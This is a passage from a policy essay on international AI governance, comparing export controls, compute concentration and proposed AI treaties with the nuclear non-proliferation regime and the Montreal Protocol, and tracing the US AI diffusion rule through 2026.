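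A shortage of test material makes such weaknesses hard to detect. Suppose a tester gives a model n harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)^n, which drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n. If the model refuses all of 3,000 English requests, the tester can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. If it refuses all of 30 Chichewa requests, the tester can rule out only rates above about 10%. A health ministry in Malawi could receive reports of "no failures" in both languages, even though the upper bound on the failure rate is a hundred times higher for the language its patients speak.

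### Who can make rules, and who lives under them

A government can enforce rules most easily on its own territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe how a regulator could require checks when a developer's data and code arrive at a data centre, and restrict a system that fails them. A law can also cover data centres abroad, but it is difficult to enforce and the host state may contest it. In the 2025 census, only 24 countries had a cloud region with chips suitable for training, and a country needs far more than some of those chips to host the training of a frontier model.

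Some governments have other ways to reach developers. The United States has jurisdiction over the companies, and the European Union controls access to a market they want. Poorer countries have little to bargain with as customers. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023 high-income countries bought 84% of those American exports, while the share of low-income countries rounded to zero. If one low-income country set demanding rules on its own, a provider could leave and lose little revenue, but a regional market would have more bargaining power.

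A government that cannot regulate how a model is trained can still decide whether its hospitals and tax offices use it, provided someone in government can evaluate the model. The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some newer tests examine activity inside the model, and outsiders can run these on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. But a large economy can hire evaluators or press a company for access, while a small one without evaluators has to rely on what the developer reports.

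Findings from abroad are a poor substitute for local evidence. The panel notes that research on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that results differ even among rich countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show effects on employment and wages near zero. There is no obvious reason to expect either result in Ghana.

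Both a cap on training compute and a rule that applies only above a compute threshold directly bind few developers. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would take about 13,000 H100 chips running at full speed for three months. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that companies that rent out compute could act as intermediaries between regulators and the customers who cross the threshold. Most other customers would notice little, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, though their share may grow.

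The indirect effects of safety rules reach much further. If a developer withdraws a model to comply, a bank in Lagos that built its fraud detection on that model bears part of the cost, though nobody in Nigeria helped decide what the rules should restrict.

Many countries have had no part in writing the rules. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General found that 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members, belonged to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Since then the General Assembly, where all members can vote, has set up the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Eight of the panel's forty members come from African countries, although they serve as individuals and have no mandate to prescribe policy. The panel's July 2026 report still used the figure of 118, crediting it to the UN's trade and development body, and added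 that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. The new UN bodies give governments a place to speak, but they do not supply delegations with engineers who can tell whether a proposed test is any good.

### Whether concentration makes restriction easier

People who want limits on advanced AI can see an advantage in this concentration. If two countries have about 82% of AI compute, an agreement between them would cover most of it, and inspectors would have relatively few companies to watch. The supply chain is even more concentrated. According to the UN panel, single firms hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps: the Dutch company ASML in the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan's TSMC in producing leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in designing AI chips.

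*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues from an American perspective that American regulation already applies to most cloud companies because they are in the United States. It adds that easy access to their chips makes foreign developers more reliant on American technology and less inclined to build alternatives that Washington oversees less. This argument treats dependence as a tool of safety policy, which many of the dependent governments object to.

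Evidence from China suggests that controlling a few suppliers slows a rival down. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

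Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China despite restrictions. If someone could gather these chips, they would make about fifty clusters of the size needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in three months. Nobody has counted the chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the volume that sellers in China handle. The two ranges overlap substantially. Trade records also differ suspiciously, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

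Verification may be harder than the small number of owners suggests. Researchers who searched public sources in 2025 could account for at most about a fifth of AI supercomputer performance. Treaty inspectors would have legal powers that researchers lack, and customs data would help them, but they would still have to find facilities whose owners prefer secrecy. The Federal Reserve's caution about the Chinese data suggests that the gaps are largest where verification would matter most. The chip market may also become less concentrated as buyers design their own chips. ITPro notes that American and Chinese companies have been shifting investment to such chips because of political tension and worries about supply.

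An agreement is easier to reach among few parties, but the two that matter most are rivals. A government that controls an indispensable supplier can also restrict everyone else without accepting any limit on itself. Concentration therefore makes restrictions easier to impose than to negotiate, and it gives the countries subject to them little influence over the terms.

### Differences among developing countries

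Cai and Guan warn against treating developing countries as a single bloc. They classify these countries by their capacity in areas such as infrastructure, research and regulation, and by what they want from AI governance. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian states, acting through ASEAN, try to balance outside rules against one another. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough capacity to pursue rules and technology of their own. Pacific island and Caribbean states mostly work within frameworks that UNESCO or regional organisations supply.

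This classification is useful but coarse. ASEAN includes Singapore, where 64.3% of working-age people use AI, and Laos, which Microsoft names as an example of low use. South Africa has cloud regions with AI chips, while the 2025 census found none in its neighbours. A policy designed for a regional average could suit hardly any of the region's countries.

Cai and Guan do not expect developing countries to form a "third pole" alongside the great powers any time soon, because their needs and dependencies differ too much. They think these countries are more likely to form looser coalitions on issues such as the price of compute, open models and data in local languages. Their recommendations include contracts that do not lock the buyer in and mutual recognition of testing tools within a region. For a Caribbean government with a handful of digital officials, access to a neighbour's test results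 may be more useful than a national data centre that it could not staff or fully use.

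## Nuclear and ozone treaties that exchanged restraint for access

A government that will never train a frontier model may still agree to limits on such models if it gets something it needs in return. Two nearly universal treaties are based on such exchanges. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with civil nuclear technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries agreed to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and richer countries paid for the change. Proposals for AI borrow mostly from the nuclear treaty, although the ozone treaty has a better record of delivering the promised help.

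### Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, US president Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share civil nuclear technology under an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, both to promote nuclear technology and to check that recipients did not use it for weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, include audits of nuclear material, inspections, cameras and seals.

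The two tasks are hard to separate because the technologies overlap. Some of the uranium in a power reactor turns into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can extract the plutonium for new fuel or a bomb. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to weapons grade. A country could therefore accept help with its power stations, acquire much of what a weapons programme needs, and decide later whether to start one.

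The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty tied help with peaceful nuclear energy to a binding promise. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards and bars exporters from supplying them with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes this as a system of rewards for states that forgo weapons. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

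The treaty's promise of restraint is more precise than its promise of access. An inspector can establish that plutonium is missing, but nobody can measure whether an exchange of technology was the "fullest possible". Article IV sets no amount of aid or timetable. A member that feels cheated can complain, or leave the treaty with three months' notice.

### India's test and the suppliers' response

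India, which has never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. Its scientists had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test alarmed nuclear exporters, who began meeting in 1975 to agree on common conditions for their sales and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

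Critics call the group a cartel because its members control most of the supply and set the terms without the buyers. The new conditions also applied to countries that had kept their promises, although an outsider had carried out the test. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes how the United States opposed sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. In every case it at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or securing stronger safeguards. Iran and South Korea had joined the treaty and could point to Article IV.

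Suppliers kept selling ordinary power reactors, and 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes by 2017. The complaint that suppliers withheld the promised access is therefore strongest for the technology to make and recycle fuel, which would free a country from foreign fuel suppliers but also bring it closest to a bomb.

The same quarrel arose over the IAEA's technical aid. When the agency's board acted against a project in Iran, developing countries including Cuba, Indonesia and Venezuela complained that it was using aid as a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to weapons. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* adds that some governments in the Global South have kept their distance from the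 agency because they cannot see how it would help them.

Some states received nuclear aid or trade without promising to forgo nuclear weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists aid that the IAEA gave to countries outside the treaty between 1997 and 2007. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its 1992 condition, and India signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States. India agreed to separate its civil and military facilities but kept its weapons, and it gained access to trade that other countries had obtained by giving weapons up.

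### Did civilian help spread weapons?

If civil nuclear assistance made weapons programmes more likely, offering it in exchange for restraint partly defeated its own purpose. Political scientists have tested whether it did, using data on several kinds of assistance, and reached conflicting answers.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is safe from misuse.

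Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) challenged Fuhrmann's article in a published exchange with him, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig had linked the spread of nuclear weapons to a narrower category of "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. If only sensitive assistance is dangerous, suppliers can train scientists freely and withhold a short list of technologies, but no such list would be enough if Fuhrmann is right.

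*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) used records of the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972, and its findings fall between these positions. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making and reprocessing fuel, were significantly more likely to seek weapons. The IAEA also inspects for misuse, so if the aid was the cause, inspection evidently did not remove the risk.

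Miller asked instead whether nuclear power programmes lead to weapons programmes. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue weapons the following year. The table gives the simple comparison, with the numbers of weapons programmes calculated from the rates and totals Miller reports.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Yearly rate |
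|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme, but countries with a reactor either working or under construction were more likely to. Miller adjusted for wealth and industry because richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to build weapons. After this adjustment, having a reactor working or under construction was associated with 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Miller found no statistically significant effect of power programmes in any of the nine main models,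 and seven of the nine estimates were negative.

The data include only 15 decisions to seek weapons, so Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power and cannot rule out a moderate effect. But the results make it hard to regard power stations as a main cause of proliferation. The historical record supports this too. Twenty-eight countries with power reactors finished or under construction never pursued weapons, and only Argentina had a power reactor running before it pursued them.

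Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear power and weapons to two political effects of a power programme. It attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Only twelve countries made fuel for the most common type of reactor in 2017, and eleven of them belonged to the suppliers' group. States that wanted to hide a weapons programme often had no power stations. In 1983 the CIA saw no weapons programme in Iraq and thought the country would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, largely in secret, and came within a few years of a basic weapon before the 1991 Gulf War.

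The studies conflict largely because they measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power station. Miller excludes research reactors, so the null result does not cover the best-known case of misuse, India's test, which used plutonium from a research reactor. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a government already considering a bomb has a reason to seek training and fuel technology. This would produce a correlation even if the help made no difference. Miller's one-year lag reduces this problem but would not account for a government that plans more than a year ahead.

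Plausibly, transfers of knowledge and sensitive equipment add to the risk, while a large, visible programme that depends on continued foreign supply partly offsets it. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to make weapons. If Miller's explanation is right, nuclear assistance is safe partly because it keeps recipients dependent on foreign suppliers, a dependence many developing countries want to escape.

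### How the Montreal Protocol paid for restraint

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries had released most of the CFCs, but China and India had more than a third of the world's people and expected to make many more refrigerators. If both had stayed outside the Montreal Protocol, their growing use of CFCs could have undone much of the reduction elsewhere.

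The Montreal Protocol restricts all its member countries, but on different dates. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay its obligations by ten years. After governments tightened the schedule, rich countries had to end nearly all production and use of CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

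Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. As membership grew, a country outside the protocol would have fewer places to buy or sell CFCs. But a non-member could trade like a member if it showed that it was complying fully, so a country could avoid the penalty by giving up the chemicals without signing.

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They objected that rich countries had caused the damage, and that extra time to comply would not pay for new factories or provide the technology to replace CFCs. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. For example, a refrigerator maker could claim for the machinery to switch chemicals, but not for an expansion it had already planned.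 The fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Recipients gained real influence over the money because developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and any decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group. The London amendment also stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on finance and technology. A country that had taken all practicable steps but received too little help could notify the secretariat, and other members could not start non-compliance proceedings until they had considered its case. Article IV of the nuclear treaty gives dissatisfied recipients no comparable protection.

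It is hard to tell whether the money or the trade rules did more to bring in China and India. The timing suggests the money was essential, since both countries had stayed out even though the trade rules were already in the 1987 text. But the rules were starting to take effect as the two countries decided whether to join, and staying out was becoming more costly.

Under the protocol, restriction and aid reinforced each other. The deadlines gave manufacturers a reason to apply for grants, which made it affordable to switch from CFCs in time. Manufacturers that had switched no longer had a reason to lobby for CFCs. The aid also brought recipients closer to compliance, because equipment for making CFC-free refrigerators is little use for making CFCs. Nuclear training and equipment, in contrast, could bring a country closer to building the weapons it had renounced.

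By 2009 every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol, but there were still failures. In the 1990s, smugglers brought cheap CFCs into the United States and Europe, and Indian companies complained about the terms foreign patent holders set for substitutes. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Later measurements traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Members report their own production and trade, but anyone with the right instruments can check the reported totals against measurements of the atmosphere.

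### Exchanges proposed for AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how to deliver the benefits they think everyone is owed. Several policy researchers have proposed treaties or institutions to do so, usually along with limits on dangerous systems.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the clearest adaptation of the nuclear exchange to AI. It proposes that member states commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and keeping non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk models. Most states willing to accept these terms could join, although the United States and its democratic allies would form the core. According to O'Keefe, these countries account for over 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, which would let them deny chips and cloud computing to states that refused the terms.

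Recipient countries could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead in deciding which benefits would make membership attractive, partly because many of them feel the IAEA's programmes fell short. The offer would also have to compete with Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions.

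A central organisation would issue safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe proposes checking compliance through expert inspections and peer review by other members, a method governments already use against money laundering. Powerful members would add their own intelligence and diplomacy. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

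Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives national regulators a similar role. They could require risk assessments, approval before training or release, and reports on how data centres use their compute, while an international agency harmonised and monitored their work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty and reviews ways to attract members, including shared research and the distribution of AI resources. One scheme it describes would require states to obtain certification and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules.

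*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less punitive model, called a "Frontier AI Collaborative". Its members would pool money to acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. The collaborative could also give governments a legitimate route to powerful AI and so reduce the pressure to compete, though the paper calls this more speculative.

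The proposals leave the meaning of "sharing" largely unsettled. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish sharing the resources to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. The best choice depends on the purpose. Cash could reduce poverty without giving a country any control over AI, while compute could support a national industry but might add to security risks. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying benefits to compliance with safety protocols, so that states have a reason to join an agreement.

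They also acknowledge that such sharing may be unnecessary, because markets may spread AI quickly without it. Leading states might refuse to share anything valuable, or use what they share to pressure weaker ones, for instance by requiring a recipient to help enforce another country's export controls. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development, while governments negotiate anything more ambitious. These measures would do a lot of good in some countries, but they would give a state little reason to accept intrusive inspections, particularly if donors were going to fund the measures anyway.

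*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities with redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and capacity-building. It also sets out what countries need before they can use the benefits.

### Where the comparisons fail

A nuclear power station needs regular deliveries of fuel, so a supplier can stop deliveries if the recipient breaks a promise. An AI provider can likewise cut off access to a hosted model, but it cannot take back weights that a country already holds. O'Keefe recognises this danger and wants benefits that members cannot keep if they defect.

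The form of access can determine whether a government gains more by complying with a treaty or by cheating. Suppose access to a model is worth 10 units a year to a government, and breaking the treaty's rules would bring it another 3. Inspectors take four years to detect the breach, and then the supplier ends access. Over ten years, a government that complies gains 100 units. One that cheats while using a hosted model gains 13 a year for four years and 3 a year for the next six, a total of 70. One that cheats while holding its own copy of the model gains 130, if the copy keeps its full value.

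Cheating breaks even if the copy is worth 5 units a year after the cut-off, half the value of continued access. The incentive to cheat would therefore depend largely on how quickly copies lose their value. Treaty members could speed up the loss by withholding newer models and replacement chips. But the threat to withhold models is weak if an expelled government can download a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3. The threat to withhold chips is stronger for now, because China makes far fewer than Nvidia. O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China were a member.

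Private ownership is another difficulty, because governments controlled most nuclear technology in 1968 and could promise to share it, while companies hold the weights of today's frontier models. A government that promised access would have to pay, compel or persuade those companies. Some companies do share voluntarily. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recall that Volvo let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties. But Volvo only had to share a design, whereas every answer from a hosted AI model uses computing power that someone must pay for. Companies could also share profits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the Windfall Clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, as an example of deliberate redistribution. Such a promise could finance a fund, though developing countries would still depend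 on the company making those profits and keeping its word.

Peaceful and harmful uses are also harder to tell apart with AI than with nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than most power reactors. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can find the same flaws for an attacker. To distinguish the two uses, someone may need to see who is using the model and what they ask it to do. If a foreign company or inspector reads a health ministry's requests, the safety check leads to a dispute over privacy and sovereignty. O'Keefe would reduce the problem by leaving models without dangerous capabilities to national law, which would exempt most everyday uses.

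Most of these proposals rely on monitoring compute, which is easier than monitoring requests. But O'Keefe warns that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop and that nobody yet knows how well chip-based checks would withstand a state determined to evade them. Governments may also refuse to let outsiders examine models they develop for their own security services. AI has no equivalent of atmospheric monitoring, which lets scientists detect a banned chemical without the producer's permission.

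The Montreal Protocol had another advantage, since manufacturers could replace CFCs and people could keep their refrigerators. A frontier model has no such replacement if its dangerous and useful abilities are inseparable. Where a safer model can do the same job, a fund like the Protocol's could pay the extra cost of using it. The fund could also pay for secure data centres, independent testing and safety data in local languages, which would help a country comply while giving it little it could misuse.

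Such a fund would still need terms that recipients helped to write. O'Keefe suggests that the allies could start by coordinating their export controls, then add formal procedures to keep powerful members from acting alone. The history of nuclear supply suggests that this order is risky, because suppliers have less reason to give buyers a vote once they can impose conditions by themselves. The United States tried to impose such conditions in January 2025 by rationing AI chips by country.

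## The US rule of January 2025 that rationed AI chips by country

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended US export licensing of advanced AI chips from a few dozen countries to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, limited how much AI compute most countries could import. The Bureau, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. No country reached its limit, so one can only calculate what the rule would have done.

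### Three groups of countries

The Bureau exempted most buyers in 18 partner countries and territories, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company there could receive chips without a licence after certifying that it would not pass them to outsiders or let outsiders train the most advanced models on them. The Bureau kept its existing near-ban on sales to Macau and to countries under US arms embargoes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 such countries, including China, Russia and some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti, South Sudan and the Central African Republic.

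Every other country was in a middle group and had a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 of them, but subtracting the other two groups from the UN's 193 members leaves about 150. The middle group included India, Switzerland, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

The Bureau gave two criteria for the favoured group. The government had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of goods to a forbidden buyer, and the country had to have companies likely to use AI in ways that advanced the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. A middle-group country that prevented all diversion could still fail the second test, which concerns political alignment more than safety.

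### The quota in chips

The Bureau set the limits in units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing a limit by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

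| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Country quota, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Quota after government security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

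Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) also equates the country quota with roughly 50,000 H100s. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the same number but for the A100, an older chip with less than a third of the H100's rating. The quota would have covered about 158,000 A100s.

Officials would normally have approved licences until a country reached its quota and refused them afterwards. Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. Ten universities or companies each buying the licence-free maximum for three years could together have imported 51,000 chips, as many as the quota allowed. But these chips had to come directly from the exporter, and that requirement could have excluded small buyers who rely on local distributors.

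A company could hold far more chips by becoming an approved data-centre operator. Companies from any country outside the embargoed group could seek approval for a particular country if they accepted US security requirements and a government review. Approved operators' chips did not count towards that country's quota. The Bureau set the operators' limits so that their clusters would stay about twelve months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

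Companies based in the United States or the 18 partners could instead get a single approval for data centres almost anywhere. They could place up to 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-group country and 25% in the group as a whole, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For a company with two million H100s, 7% would be 140,000, nearly three times the national quota. A middle-group country could therefore easily have had most of its compute in foreign-owned data centres.

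### What a country could have done with its quota

A country that bought all 50,000 chips and ran them in one cluster at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would take nine to ten months. The country could therefore have trained a model close to the 2025 frontier if it used the chips for nothing else. But the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed quota that was just enough for a frontier model one year would provide about 4% of the compute needed two years later.

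A single buyer with 1,700 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, which is far too few to train a frontier model but enough for serious work. The Diplomat notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 2,000 chips. If the buyer ran finished models instead, the 1,700 chips could hold at most 48 copies of Kimi K3, and fewer in practice because requests in progress also take up memory, but a health ministry could do a lot with just a handful.

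The quotas would therefore have affected ambitious national developers and large cloud companies much more than hospitals or universities. They were also the same for countries of very different sizes, so 50,000 chips would have meant one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta.

### Controls on weights

The Bureau also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it planned to refuse most applications to send them outside the favoured group. It reasoned that thieves can copy stolen weights without limit and that a terrorist group with a copy could keep the model's abilities permanently.

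The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being, and saw no point in restricting a model weaker than one anybody could download. The exemption would have widened each time someone published a better open model. The rule also did not restrict hosted access, so a company in Nairobi could have kept using the newest American models over the internet.

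### The reasons for the rule and the objections to it

The Bureau issued the rule mainly because advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It cited Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. The Bureau acknowledged, mentioning the UN's development goals, that the world would lose many of AI's benefits if trustworthy foreign users could not get chips. It chose to let powerful models spread in stages, so that people could first learn about the risks of each generation. This resembles Toner's adaptation buffer.

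Industry and allied governments protested, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their protests as the background to the rule's withdrawal. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in selling more chips, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also makes a strategic argument for doing so. His written testimony to the US Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), argues that America benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. A quota could push buyers towards a rival supplier. Few could have switched in the short run, since Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, but guaranteed demand from frustrated customers might have helped Huawei to grow.

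Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, so a company could equip a data centre in Germany freely but needed a licence or special approval for an identical one in Poland. Rhodium Group objected that this split the EU's internal market, and that the limits defied market logic and might soon become obsolete.

The middle group as a whole objected to its standing as well as to the limits on its chip supply, because the United States was dictating how much of a basic technology its members could own. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, warned that such states might seek a "Third Way" that gave them more autonomy from Washington.

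Some defenders of the rule's aims conceded part of this. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that works on security, wanted to keep quota-like limits only for countries able to overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to let small quantities of chips flow easily to other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a case for keeping country groups in some form but identified three competing aims: controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with other governments. The third is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a country's trade concessions don't make the chips it receives any safer.

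### From quotas to packages

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department promised to rescind the diffusion rule and replace it later. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the department also warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate US export controls, with penalties that included prison. Middle-group countries escaped the quota on American chips but learned the same day that buying the main Chinese alternative might expose them to penalties.

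The new administration then turned to promoting exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide, and Trump signed orders to carry out the plan that month. Officials developed a programme to sell the "full AI technology stack" as a package of chips, models and the other layers of an AI system. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, describes the programme and a related agreement, the Pax Silica declaration, in which 24 governments pledged to cooperate on secure AI supply chains. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" through such partnerships.

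Gulf states gained most visibly from the change. The five-gigawatt campus planned for the United Arab Emirates could power about 3.5 million H100s, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. That is about seventy times the abandoned quota. The UAE was one of the two countries for which CNAS had particularly wanted a limit.

In January 2026 the administration also relaxed its policy on China and began to consider some chip sales there case by case, instead of presuming refusal. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the change applied to chips with a rating below 21,000 that also met a limit on memory speed. The H100's rating is well below 21,000. Conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. A year earlier,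 Washington had proposed rationing such chips to countries including Kenya and Poland to guard against China.

Meanwhile the diffusion rule was neither formally repealed nor enforced, and Pillsbury, a law firm, observed that companies had to judge for themselves what risks to take. The Bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Bureau had to clarify that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences under a 2023 requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the confusion to the way the administration had dropped the diffusion rule.

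### The rules in force in December 2026

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on weights. Earlier controls governed where chips went but not who used them over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count together towards this limit. Data centres that already provided this much had 90 days to obtain a licence.

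The Bureau also restored licence requirements for countries including Kazakhstan and the Gulf states, and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

| Buyer's country | January 2025 rule (never enforced) | Rules in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Exempt if the buyer certifies | No licence based on destination |
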